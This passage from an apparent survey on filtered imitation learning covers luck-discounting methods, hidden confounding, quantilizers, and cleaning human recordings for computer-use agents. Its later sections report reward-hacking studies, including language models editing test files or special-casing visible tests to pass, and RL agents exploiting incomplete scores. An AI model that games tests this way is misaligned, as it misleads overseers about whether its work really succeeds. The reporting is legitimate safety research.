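Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the log comes from a nearly perfect player, and half from a player that only stacks pieces in that column and relies on the opponent's mistake to win. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, a player scores 1 for building a tile worth 128. That log mixes a trained player with one that moves at random. The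 best possible average is 1 on every task.

| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | about 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's table lists 0.8 for return-conditioning in Connect Four, but its text gives 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. Training on all five million steps of one log instead of 5% of them did not help return-conditioning, but it brought ESPER closer to its targets.

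The games score little more than success or failure, so a lucky move should not score higher than a good one. Return-conditioning probably did badly because it blends the two players, copying the weak player's moves in proportion to that player's lucky wins. A user can instead condition ESPER on the strong player's average return.

ESPER loses little when luck plays no part, because each recording can then form its own group and keep its own return. On nine D4RL logs of simulated walking robots, it averaged 64.2, compared with 62.7 for Decision Transformer. ESPER's main weakness is the network that predicts the next situation. If it predicts badly, as it might with camera images of a crumpled shirt, luck can influence the groups without showing up in training. ESPER's networks also train against each other, which makes them sensitive to their settings, and the same log can produce different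 groups.

### Other ways to discount luck

Dichotomy of Control, the method of Yang and colleagues, summarizes each recording's future in a learned code $z$. It requires that, given the history and the action, the code share no information with the next reward or the next situation:

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Unlike ESPER, the method also handles randomness in the rewards. To run the policy, the program samples many codes, predicts the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest prediction. Conditioning on the code also avoids blending two behaviors that have the same average return.

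Yang and colleagues proved that the policy's actual return matches the predicted return if the networks train perfectly and actions lead to rewards and new situations with the same probabilities in the log as in the world. They tested the method on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' last example. After 1,000 samples, return-conditioning and filtered BC still chose equally between the two actions, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. In a second test, an agent crossed a frozen lake where it sometimes slipped sideways. The methods did about equally well when 30% of the logged actions were random. At 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, but Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy.

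A value model can do the averaging too, as in AWR. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one to predict the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the return after an action. The policy then minimizes

$$\lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \left| \kappa - \mathbb{1}[u < 0] \right| u^2, \qquad u = \frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

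where $\hat{a}_t$ is the policy's action and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the predictions for it. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second penalizes an action whose average return differs from the target. With $\kappa$ above 0.5, falling short costs more than overshooting. So when a lucky gamble has a return of 1 in the log, the second term pushes the policy toward actions that earn 1 on average.

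This method also came close to the best result on the two-action example. On nine D4RL logs, it averaged 82.4, while Decision Transformer averaged 77.7. The robots in those logs have little randomness, so this gain probably comes from combining parts of recordings rather than from discounting luck. The first term still favors the logged action, and the value model can overrate actions that nobody tried.

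Villaflor and colleagues plan for the worst case. They train one network to generate possible behaviors for the car and another to generate possible responses from traffic, then choose the behavior whose worst predicted outcome is best.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, avoid predicting traffic. Their method, UNREST, uses two networks that predict the return, one before the latest situation is known and one after. If the two predictions differ a lot, something outside the car's control has just had a large effect, such as another driver pulling out. The method marks these moments as uncertain and divides each recording accordingly:

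- In predictable stretches, the policy's target is the sum of the rewards up to the next uncertain moment, along with the number of steps until then. Luck later in the drive no longer affects the label.
- In uncertain stretches, the policy gets no target and simply imitates the driver.

Li and colleagues trained on 30 hours of simulated driving by an autopilot. The table shows driving scores, which combine progress, safety and comfort.

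| Method | Familiar town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 51.9 | 45.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 | 47.6 |
| ESPER | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Worst-case planning | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| UNREST | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| The autopilot itself | 74.0 | 75.3 |

In the familiar town, ESPER did no better than Decision Transformer, possibly because long drives in traffic are too complicated for its networks to predict. With worst-case planning, the car committed the fewest infractions, but it often stood still and completed only 37% of its route on average, compared with 84% with UNREST.

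In uncertain moments, UNREST copies the demonstrator, including any mistakes. This is a drawback for human logs because people are probably more likely to make mistakes at a busy junction than on an empty road. The autopilot's recordings could not be used to test this.

All of these methods have to learn something about the environment:

| Method | What it uses to discount luck | What it has to learn |
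|---|---|---|
| ESPER | The average return of a group | Which situation follows each action |
| Dichotomy of Control | A code that carries no information about chance | Which rewards and situations are likely after each action |
| Critic-guided Decision Transformer | A penalty on actions with the wrong average return | The average return after each action |
| Worst-case planning | The worst of several predicted futures | The range of possible futures |
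| UNREST | Rewards up to the next uncertain moment | How much each new situation changes the expected return |

Filtering and return-conditioning methods all learn from the log which actions lead to high returns, so they assume that an action would have the same results if the policy took it as it had in the log.

### When the demonstrator knew more than the log

That assumption fails when demonstrators react to something missing from the log, as when the operator pushes straight in because they can see the hole already lines up. Statisticians call a cause that affects both the action and its outcome a confounder. Averaging over more attempts evens out luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of an unrecorded confounder.

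In a hypothetical hospital, doctors treat 100 patients with a mild form of a disease and 100 with a severe form. The doctors see how ill each patient is, but the log contains only the treatment and whether the patient survived.

| | Light care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 patients, 72 survive (90%) | 20 patients, 19 survive (95%) |
| Severe | 20 patients, 6 survive (30%) | 80 patients, 40 survive (50%) |
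| Total | 100 patients, 78 survive (78%) | 100 patients, 59 survive (59%) |

Intensive care is better for both groups, but light care looks better in the totals because doctors gave it mostly to less ill patients. Keeping only the survivors raises the share of light care from 50% to $78/137$, or 57%. The next table shows what would happen if policies without access to severity treated the same 200 patients.

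| Policy | Light care | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 50% | 68.5% |
| Clone of the whole log | 50% | 66.3% |
| Clone of the survivors | 57% | 65.4% |
| AWR with learned averages, temperature 0.1 | 87% | 61.6% |
| Always the treatment with the best average | 100% | 60.0% |
| Always intensive care | 0% | 72.5% |

Plain cloning already loses some performance because it can't match the treatment to the patient. The methods that deal best with luck do the most harm here, because they follow the misleading averages most closely. ESPER could group the patients by treatment, find averages of 0.78 and 0.59, and choose light care for everyone. Its test for luck would not detect the problem, since a patient's group adds no information about survival in the log once the treatment is known.

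Russo's guarantee doesn't apply because the log doesn't record severity. If it did, filtering would lower the share of light care from 80% to 79% for mild cases and from 20% to 13% for severe ones.

This error can arise in many ways in real logs. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, point out that doctors may take into account a patient's appearance or social circumstances, which the records often leave out. Drivers may similarly react to road conditions that the log omits. If they slow down on ice, slow driving may go with more crashes, and a filter that removes crashes would then teach a car to drive faster. Simulated logs can have this problem too. Villaflor and colleagues recorded an autopilot that had privileged information about the simulation, so some of its good results may depend on things that the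 trained policy can't detect.

### Why more data does not help, and what does

Pace and colleagues use a small example to show that two different worlds can produce the same log, and this is also true of the hospital log. In one world, patients don't differ in severity, doctors choose treatments by tossing a coin, and light care really is better. In the other, the four survival rates in the hospital table are true, and intensive care is better. Both worlds give 78 survivors out of 100 with light care and 59 with intensive care. Even a log of a million patients would show the same percentages in both worlds, so we couldn't use it to determine which one is real.

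Of the 100 patients who got light care, 78 survived, but nobody knows how many of the 100 who got intensive care would have survived with light care. If all 200 had received light care, between 39% and 89% would have survived. For intensive care, the range is 29.5% to 79.5%. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the log alone which treatment is better.

Every defense therefore needs either new information or an assumption. The simplest is to record the missing cause or a proxy for it, such as blood pressure for the severity of an illness. This works if the recorded measurements account for everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Another is to record the steps through which an action affects the outcome, which works only if the hidden cause doesn't directly influence those steps.

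Some methods assume that the hidden cause follows a simple pattern. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) describes the most common assumption as a memoryless hidden cause, roughly one that takes a fresh random value at every step. This might describe brief gusts of wind, but not the severity of an illness. Pace and colleagues assume that the hidden cause stays the same throughout an episode, which suits severity better, at least over a short hospital stay.

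Their method trains several models of the world that all fit the log but make different guesses about the hidden cause. For each action, it measures how much the models disagree about the value, and lowers the estimate accordingly:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \, \text{Var}_w\left[ Q_w(s,a) \right]$$

$w$ runs over the models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pace and colleagues call this disagreement delphic uncertainty. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it doesn't shrink as the log grows. They added the penalty to CQL and reported better policies on a simulated sepsis task and real health records.

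The penalty makes a policy cautious, but it can't determine which world is real. If the two possible hospital worlds are treated as equally likely models, light care has an average value of 0.69 and intensive care 0.66. The models' estimates differ more for light care, but the method would prefer intensive care only if $\lambda$ were above about 9, and nothing in the log indicates that this is the right setting. The result also depends on whether the set of models includes one like the real world.

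Choosing actions at random removes the problem. If doctors had chosen each patient's treatment by coin flip, survival would have been 60% with light care and 72.5% with intensive care, and keeping only the survivors' records would have raised the share of intensive care from 50% to 55%. Doing this in a hospital requires a clinical trial. It is much easier with a robot, because the engineer can choose at random before each attempt whether to tell the operator to align the key or push straight in. The operator has to follow the instruction even when the other choice looks better.

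During a robot's own attempts, its policy can react only to its inputs. If the engineer logs all of them, no unrecorded cause can influence both the action and the outcome. Human corrections can introduce such causes, because a person who takes over may notice things that the cameras miss.

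## When high returns reward something the demonstrators did not intend

Suppose a log holds 1,000 jobs at a machine, each scored by how quickly it was finished. The recorded times are accurate and don't depend on luck. The operators are supposed to test the emergency stop before each job, and they agree that the test matters, but in 50 jobs someone in a hurry skipped it. Skipping the test saves time, so 30 of those 50 jobs are among the fastest 100.

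| | Fastest 100 | Other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the test | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did the test | 70 | 880 | 950 |

An engineer who keeps only the fastest tenth of jobs raises the share that skip the test from 5% to 30%. The methods that discount luck would not help, because skipping the test does make a job faster. The return measures speed correctly but omits whether the test was run, which the operators cared about.

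### The most that a cut can do

There is a limit to how much damage a single cut can do. If the engineer keeps a fraction $q$ of the recordings, then for any behavior $b$

$$P(b \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(b \text{ and kept})}{q} \le \frac{P(b)}{q}$$

Keeping a tenth of the jobs can make a behavior at most ten times as common, so skipping could have reached 50% of the kept jobs if all 50 of those jobs had been among the fastest 100. This limit applies to any behavior, including shortcuts nobody has thought of.

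Weighted cloning has a similar limit, which is the largest weight divided by the average weight. For return-conditioning, the return coverage replaces $q$. Guidance can exceed the limit. With $\beta = 2$ and "among the fastest tenth" as the label, skipping would rise to 78%, more than 15 times its rate in the log.

Jessica Taylor based a proposal for safer AI, the quantilizer (2016), on this limit. The concern was programs that maximize an incomplete score, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For example, a program that only tries to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

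Taylor showed that actions drawn from the top tenth of the trusted distribution do at most ten times as much harm, on average, as actions drawn from the whole distribution. This limit holds even if nobody has listed the harmful actions. If people cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000, whereas a maximizer might choose the disastrous action every time. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm within this limit.

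Filtered BC is almost the same procedure, with a log of demonstrations as the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, made the connection explicit. Let $U$ be the recorded score of an attempt and $I$ the value of everything the score leaves out, and suppose that the demonstrators lose at most $k$ on average through what the score leaves out. If $I$ is never above $c$, then

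$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[U + I] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $c = 0$, the unrecorded part can only do harm, and this case is Taylor's guarantee. The last term covers unrecorded benefits, such as care or courtesy, which a filter can remove. If these benefits could be arbitrarily large, $c$ would have no upper limit, and only plain cloning of the whole log would have any guarantee.

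### Where the limit stops holding

The limit applies to the recordings the engineer keeps. Even a policy that learns them perfectly can exceed it, because the situations the policy encounters depend on the environment.

Suppose the machine jams in 100 of the 1,000 jobs. In 96 of these, the operator stops the machine before clearing the jam, and in four the operator reaches in while it is running. Clearing a jam takes so long that only two of these jobs are among the fastest tenth, and in both the operator reached in. The share of recordings that show this rises from 0.4% in the full log to 2% in the kept set, which is well within the limit. But the robot will still meet a jam in 10% of its jobs, and both of its examples of clearing one show the operator reaching into the running machine. It will therefore reach in during 10% of its jobs, 25 times as often as the operators did.

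For a single situation $s$, the limit is $1/P(\text{kept} \mid s)$ instead of $1/q$. For a jam, the limit is 50, because filtering keeps only 2% of the jobs with a jam. An engineer can check this by counting how many recordings of each unusual situation remain after filtering.

Real policies also have to generalize from a finite number of recordings, and the limit doesn't determine what they will do in situations that no recording covers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyzes a related safeguard, in which a program seeks reward but has to stay close to a learned imitation of people, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The safeguard can fail even if the imitator is ideal in theory and has a great deal of human data. After any simple event that has never happened before, the program can switch to a simple reward-maximizing strategy. A filtered clone doesn't search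 for reward in this way, so it is probably less prone to this failure, but the result is still a reason not to treat closeness to a trained imitator as closeness to people.

Repeated selection is a more ordinary way to exceed the limit. Suppose a robot performs new jobs with the filtered policy, the engineer keeps the jobs that beat the original time, and skipping saves as much time as before. Skipping then rises from 30% to 78% after the second round and 97% after the third.

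Selecting single actions has a similar effect within one attempt. If an engineer drops the worse half of the actions at each of ten decisions, a particular sequence can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute such policies efficiently, but it assumes that harms are independent. That assumption would be wrong for the emergency stop if skipping one test is usually harmless but skipping ten in a row lets a fault go unnoticed.

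### Shortcuts that spread

An incomplete score can make a rare shortcut common, remove a good habit that lowers the score, or produce a combination of actions that no demonstrator performed. The evidence differs for each effect, and little of it comes from human demonstrations.

Carey looked for amplified shortcuts in recordings of people playing games, using scores that differed from the real goal:

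- In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to collect points indefinitely. The score was the ordinary game score, and the real goal was to score well without this trick. The log had 380 recordings.
- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill, but the score rewarded being far to the right. The log had 901 recordings.
- In Hopper, a simulated leg has to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The log had 3,835 recordings.

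Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three games. The pinball agent trapped the ball, the Mountain Car agent stayed on the hill without finishing, and the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over. Clones trained on filtered demonstrations did better than these agents on the real goal. They did somewhat worse than plain clones in Mountain Car and pinball. In Hopper, keeping only the top 1% of demonstrations clearly improved on plain cloning, because leaning forward was associated with better hopping in the human recordings. In pinball, stricter filtering had no clear effect on the score or on ball trapping.

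No published case seems to show a filter accidentally making a rare human shortcut common. Mountain Car is the closest example in human data, but it is a weak one because the loss was small, the experiment had five training runs per setting, and Carey chose the score to be misleading.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example in data from a language model. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the test to accept anything.

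OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those were cheats. Because the filter kept about 97% of the solutions, it can't have raised the share of cheats by more than a factor of about 1.03.

The amplification came later, when the team trained other models on the filtered solutions and then used reinforcement learning, with passing the test as the main reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on the filtered solutions first, it ended up cheating in 96.3% of its answers, about 80 times the rate in the data. Models differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, while two others learned to cheat without any demonstrations, so removing every example is not always enough to prevent cheating.

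The share of cheats in the data also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. With 5%, the models started cheating later, and two of the three cheated less in the end. One of those two reached a cheating rate of about 19%, compared with roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. If something similar holds for robots, a cut that raises skipping from 5% to 30% would do further harm once the robot starts practicing with the same score.

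### Habits that disappear

The $1/q$ limit gives much less protection to good habits. If a habit appears in a share $h$ of the recordings, it is missing from $1-h$, and that share can grow by a factor of $1/q$. The habit is therefore sure to appear only in

$$1 - \frac{1-h}{q}$$

of the kept recordings, or in none if this is negative. With $q = 0.1$, any habit that appears in 90% of the log or less can vanish. If operators wait for passers-by in 60% of jobs, and waiting costs a few seconds, the fastest tenth may not contain a single example. Failing to wait would have become only 2.5 times as common, which is far below the limit of ten.

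There seems to be no documented case of this with care or courtesy in human recordings either. The closest evidence is the simple progress model in the shoe-lacing project, which gave no credit for putting the lace down to get a better grip. The project chose a different model, so nobody found out what a policy trained with the simple one would have done.

In *Countdown-Code*, some models that had been solving puzzles honestly stopped doing so as cheating became more common. An honest attempt can fail, but an edited test always passes, so honest attempts score lower on average. However, this happened during reinforcement learning, not through filtering.

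### Combinations that nobody demonstrated

A robot can take each step from a demonstration but combine the steps in a way no demonstrator did. Suppose two operators each record half of the log for a repair task. One switches off the power and works with bare hands, while the other leaves the power on and wears insulating gloves. Both methods are safe, but the recordings don't show whether the power is on.

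A cloned policy without memory leaves the power on half the time and goes without gloves half the time, so in a quarter of its jobs it works on a live machine with bare hands, which neither operator ever did. A method that learns the value of single steps would stitch these two shortcuts together every time, because each precaution takes time and the score omits the danger. The $1/q$ limit doesn't protect against this, because it applies only to behavior in the recordings. Carey likewise proves that once a strategy includes an undemonstrated action, there is no limit on how bad its unrecorded effects can be.

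New combinations of skills can also be useful. With step-by-step spoken coaching, the general robot model $\pi_{0.7}$ loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer by combining skills in a way its training data had not shown. Ai and colleagues also had it fold a T-shirt on a type of robot for which there were no laundry recordings, and it did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

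Khalifa and colleagues gave ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests to language models they had trained on puzzles. Some models wrote code that returned the expected answers to those tests, although the cheats in their training data had mostly worked by changing the test file. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% used such tricks before training and 38% did after. These figures come from another language model's judgments, which agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human judges. The 3% before training also means that the trick was not entirely new to the model.

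No comparable accident seems to have been reported for a policy trained on human demonstrations. This is weak reassurance, because most published tests measure only success, speed or score, and so would not detect a missing precaution.

### Correct labels that leave a tendency behind

It might seem that an engineer could solve the problem by labeling the shortcut and deleting every recording that contains it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a case in which this failed. The data came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and the experiment went as follows:

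1. The model received programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, its code had to treat that case as an exception.
2. An instruction urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. It wrote such an exception in 28% of its attempts.
3. The team sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions. A language model graded them, and the team caught two or three errors by hand, which left 146 examples.
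4. The team deleted the instruction from the examples and trained the model on them.

After training, the model wrote exceptions more often on new problems of the same kind, even though the training examples contained only honest solutions. The rate fell when the team left the instruction in those examples.

This probably happened because the examples contained the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of the reasoning included a mention of the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one test was wrong. The labels were correct about the final code, but training also reinforced the focus on tests in the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the code alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

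The effect depends on the model being trained. The same examples made GPT-4o write more exceptions but reduced them in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had written many to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more exceptions than leaving it in. The experiment covers only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. According to the paper, this mechanism probably doesn't explain why leading models cheat today.

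Removing the cheats worked much better in *Countdown-Code*. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheat before training and then ran the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Filtering may have worked better here because nobody had urged o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained less reasoning about how to cheat.

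Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human recordings, but the same thing could happen. Suppose the operators get a bonus for speed while recording, and the engineer deletes every job in which they skipped the test. In the remaining jobs, they may still reach for the start button before the test has finished, then wait. These jobs contain no skipped test, so the engineer would keep them, and the robot would learn to reach for the button early.

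The experiment suggests two precautions. One is to log the conditions people worked under, such as the bonus, and give them to the policy as an input, which corresponds to leaving the instruction in. The other is to record demonstrations under instructions that encourage care. Azarbal and others later developed a similar method for language models, which collects answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then trains the model on those answers with more permissive instructions.

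### Several labels, or a separate limit on cost

If the engineer knows that the test matters, a second label solves the problem in the original example. The fastest tenth of the 950 jobs that include the test are 95 jobs, none of which skip it. *Countdown-Code* is evidence that this can work, and $\pi_{0.7}$ already combines labels for speed, quality and mistakes.

More labels also make the selection stricter. If a tenth of recordings are fast enough, a fifth have the top quality rating, and the two are unrelated, only 2% meet both criteria. A behavior that neither label measures can then be up to 50 times as common in that 2% as in the full set, so adding a label can increase the danger from shortcuts nobody thought to label.

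Combining the labels into a single score requires deciding how many seconds a skipped test is worth. If skipping saves 20 seconds and the penalty is 15, skipping still raises the score. A constrained decision transformer avoids this by taking separate targets for reward and for cost, the quantity to be limited. In the example, the cost would be 1 for a skipped test and 0 otherwise, and the user would ask for a fast job with a cost of 0.

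Policies often miss the cost target, however. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the actual cost could be well above or well below it, depending on the task. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts the two targets:

1. Start with cautious targets that are known to keep the average cost under the limit.
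2. Run the policy and measure its actual reward and cost.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results for untried targets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Try new targets only if the predicted cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below the limit.
5. When the range of safe targets stops growing, search within it for the highest reward.

If the model's assumptions hold, the average cost stays under the limit for every target PLS tries, with a probability the user chooses. In tests by Wachi and colleagues on nine simulated robot tasks, PLS was the only one of seven methods to keep the cost within the limit on every task. The table compares PLS with the same kind of policy when its cost target is set to the limit. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

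| Task | Reward, fixed targets | Cost, fixed targets | Reward, PLS | Cost, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, circling | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone, circling | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

On the circling tasks, PLS gave up a little reward to get below the cost limit. On the hopping task, the fixed targets had made the policy too cautious, and PLS earned more reward by letting the cost rise closer to the limit.

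The guarantee requires conditions much like those for return-conditioning, except that the log must cover the combination of reward and cost that the user asks for. Wachi and colleagues also warn that a few unsafe runs may occur in practice, because an accurate model is not always available. The guarantee applies to averages, so a policy that skips one test in 100 satisfies a limit of 0.01. If a test must happen every time, it would be better to build the machine so that it can't start without one.

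Both a second label and a cost limit require someone to have thought of the omission and recorded it.

### Milder cuts and questions for the demonstrators

Removing fewer recordings also protects against omissions that nobody has thought of. The table shows the largest share of the kept recordings that could contain a shortcut found in 5% of the log. It also shows how much of the log must contain a habit to guarantee that some examples of it are kept.

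| Recordings kept | Most that the shortcut can reach | A habit survives if it appears in |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 90% | 5.6% | more than 10% |
| Fastest 50% | 10% | more than 50% |
| Fastest 20% | 25% | more than 80% |
| Fastest 10% | 50% | more than 90% |

Dropping only the slowest tenth of jobs will probably preserve common habits, and it may remove many of the worst fumbles. But it can delete every example of something rare and slow, such as the proper way to clear a jam. It also improves the policy less when mistakes are spread throughout the log. If the engineer suspects that the score is incomplete, a mild cut seems the better default, and a stricter one makes sense only if there is reason to think the fastest jobs are also the ones the operators would be happy to repeat.

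The operators can help to settle that. If the engineer shows them discarded recordings and asks why those jobs took so long, their answers could reveal habits that the filter has removed. The answers would rarely reveal an amplified shortcut, because the shortcuts are mostly in the recordings that the engineer kept. In the example, a random sample of ten discarded jobs has a 20% chance of including a skipped test, compared with 97% for ten kept jobs. The engineer should therefore ask about both groups.

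It would be sensible to hide the times during these interviews so that they don't bias the answers. Operators may also be reluctant to admit that they skipped a test, especially if they earned a bonus for speed, so a colleague who knows the job might be a better judge of the fast recordings. No published study seems to have measured how much such interviews improve a filtered policy. But they cost little compared with recording new demonstrations, and an answer such as "I was waiting for someone to pass" shows the engineer which label is missing.

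## Cleaning human records for computer-use agents and language models

Computer-use agents are programs that carry out tasks with a screen, mouse and keyboard, and developers train them on recordings of people using computers. These recordings are easier to review than robot demonstrations because they consist of clicks, shortcuts and typed text, whereas a robot operator watching a replay may not remember what each small movement was for. The end state often shows whether the task is done, for example whether a file has the right contents. A language model can also judge a single step from the instruction and the screen, so an engineer can label steps without training a value model.

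### How AgentNet records people

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduced AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people performed on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A program ran in the background on the annotators' own computers and recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and a text description of what was on the screen. Earlier projects had asked for demonstrations without errors, but *OpenCUA* dropped this rule because it limits a model's ability to notice and recover from errors.

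One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals. OpenCUA turns them into training examples in two steps:

1. Rules merge the signals into actions. Key presses become typed text, and only the start and end of each mouse movement remain. A pointer that wanders before a click therefore leaves no trace.
2. The software pairs each action with a video frame from before it. For a click, it goes back to before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer might already be over the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

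The resulting recordings average 18.6 steps. People checked every recording and graded how clear, varied and complex the task was, so the grades are little help in finding mistakes.

### Judging a step from the screens around it

OpenCUA finds mistakes with a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it uses in three roles:

- The reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and checks the action itself. If the step is wrong or redundant, it writes down why, and training ignores the step. Otherwise it describes what changed.
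- The generator writes the reasoning that might lead to each action. It has the earlier reflections as input, so it can mention a mistake that the next action repairs.
- The summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matches the task.

The usual way to ignore a step is to mask it, which means leaving it out of the training loss but keeping it in the history. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *WebSTAR*, write this as

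$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{n} m_n \log \pi(a_n \mid I, h_n)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $h_n$ is the history up to step $n$, and $m_n$ is 0 for a rejected step and 1 for any other.

Suppose someone deletes the wrong column of a spreadsheet, presses undo, and deletes the right one. With a mask, the model isn't trained to delete the wrong column, but it still learns to press undo after a wrong deletion. If the engineer also removed the error from the history, the model would learn to press undo for no apparent reason.

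Wang and colleagues tested the reflective reasoning on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that scripts can check. A model trained with shorter reasoning completed 11.5% of the tasks, and one trained with reflective reasoning completed 15.3%. They suspect that the model became better at correcting itself. But the reasoning differs at every step between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the rejected steps. Reasoning of some kind clearly mattered, since a model trained on about 27,000 recordings with only screens and actions completed 4.4% of the tasks.

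The reflector also rejects redundant steps, which are not always mistakes. For example, reopening a draft email to check the recipient does not advance the task. If the reflector marks this step as redundant, the agent loses an example of checking, much as a speed filter removes a slow safety check from a robot's log.

Errors that the reflector misses could do more harm than they would in an ordinary log. The generator has to write a reason for every action, so it will probably invent a plausible one for a wrong click, and the agent will then learn that reason along with the mistake.

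### Human screen recordings in 2026

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, cleaned existing phone and web recordings, some collected from people and some labeled automatically. They had a model predict each recorded action again and dropped the steps where its agreement with the recording was below 0.3. That left 81,000 steps from 9,000 recordings. After the full training, which also included reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model had a task completion rate on a phone test 12.2 percentage points higher than the model it started from. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the filter.

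A filter of this kind removes actions that the model considers unlikely. It catches many misclicks, but it also removes an expert's unusual shortcuts and keeps bad habits that the model considers likely. Yang and colleagues point out that several actions can be right on the same screen. For the same reason, OpenCUA's test set lists several acceptable actions for each step.

*HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a filter for phone recordings made by human annotators. It compares the screens before and after each action and discards the whole recording if the sequence of steps is illogical or the screen doesn't change as it should. If someone taps a button that doesn't respond and then finds another way, the filter would probably discard that recording too, losing a useful example of recovery.

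*T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that extracts actions from human-made video tutorials. If it can't verify where a click landed, it drops the click from training but keeps a description of it in the history of later steps. The system mostly removes its own extraction errors rather than the presenter's mistakes.

Screenshots can also hide the reason for an action. For instance, if a menu opens and closes between two screenshots, a second click on it may look redundant when it was necessary. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that computer-use agents need continuous video rather than sparse screenshots. The largest earlier open collection, ScaleCUA, holds 2 million screenshots, which they equate to less than 20 hours of video. Their collection has 55 hours of video covering about 10,000 tasks.

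Long recordings are probably harder to judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests model judges on 166 hours of human screen recordings, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators write two instructions that differ in one requirement and record a demonstration of each. Swapping the instructions turns each correct demonstration into a failure, so a judge can't identify these failures by looking for clumsy behavior.

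### How much step filters help

The clearest measurements of filtering come from recordings of agents. He et al. collected 13,338 runs of an OpenAI computer-use agent on live websites, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored each step from 0 to 10. Although every run had succeeded, only 46,000 of the 97,000 steps scored above 5. A model trained on all the steps completed 29.9% of the test tasks on average, while one trained only on the steps that scored above 5 completed 39.6%.

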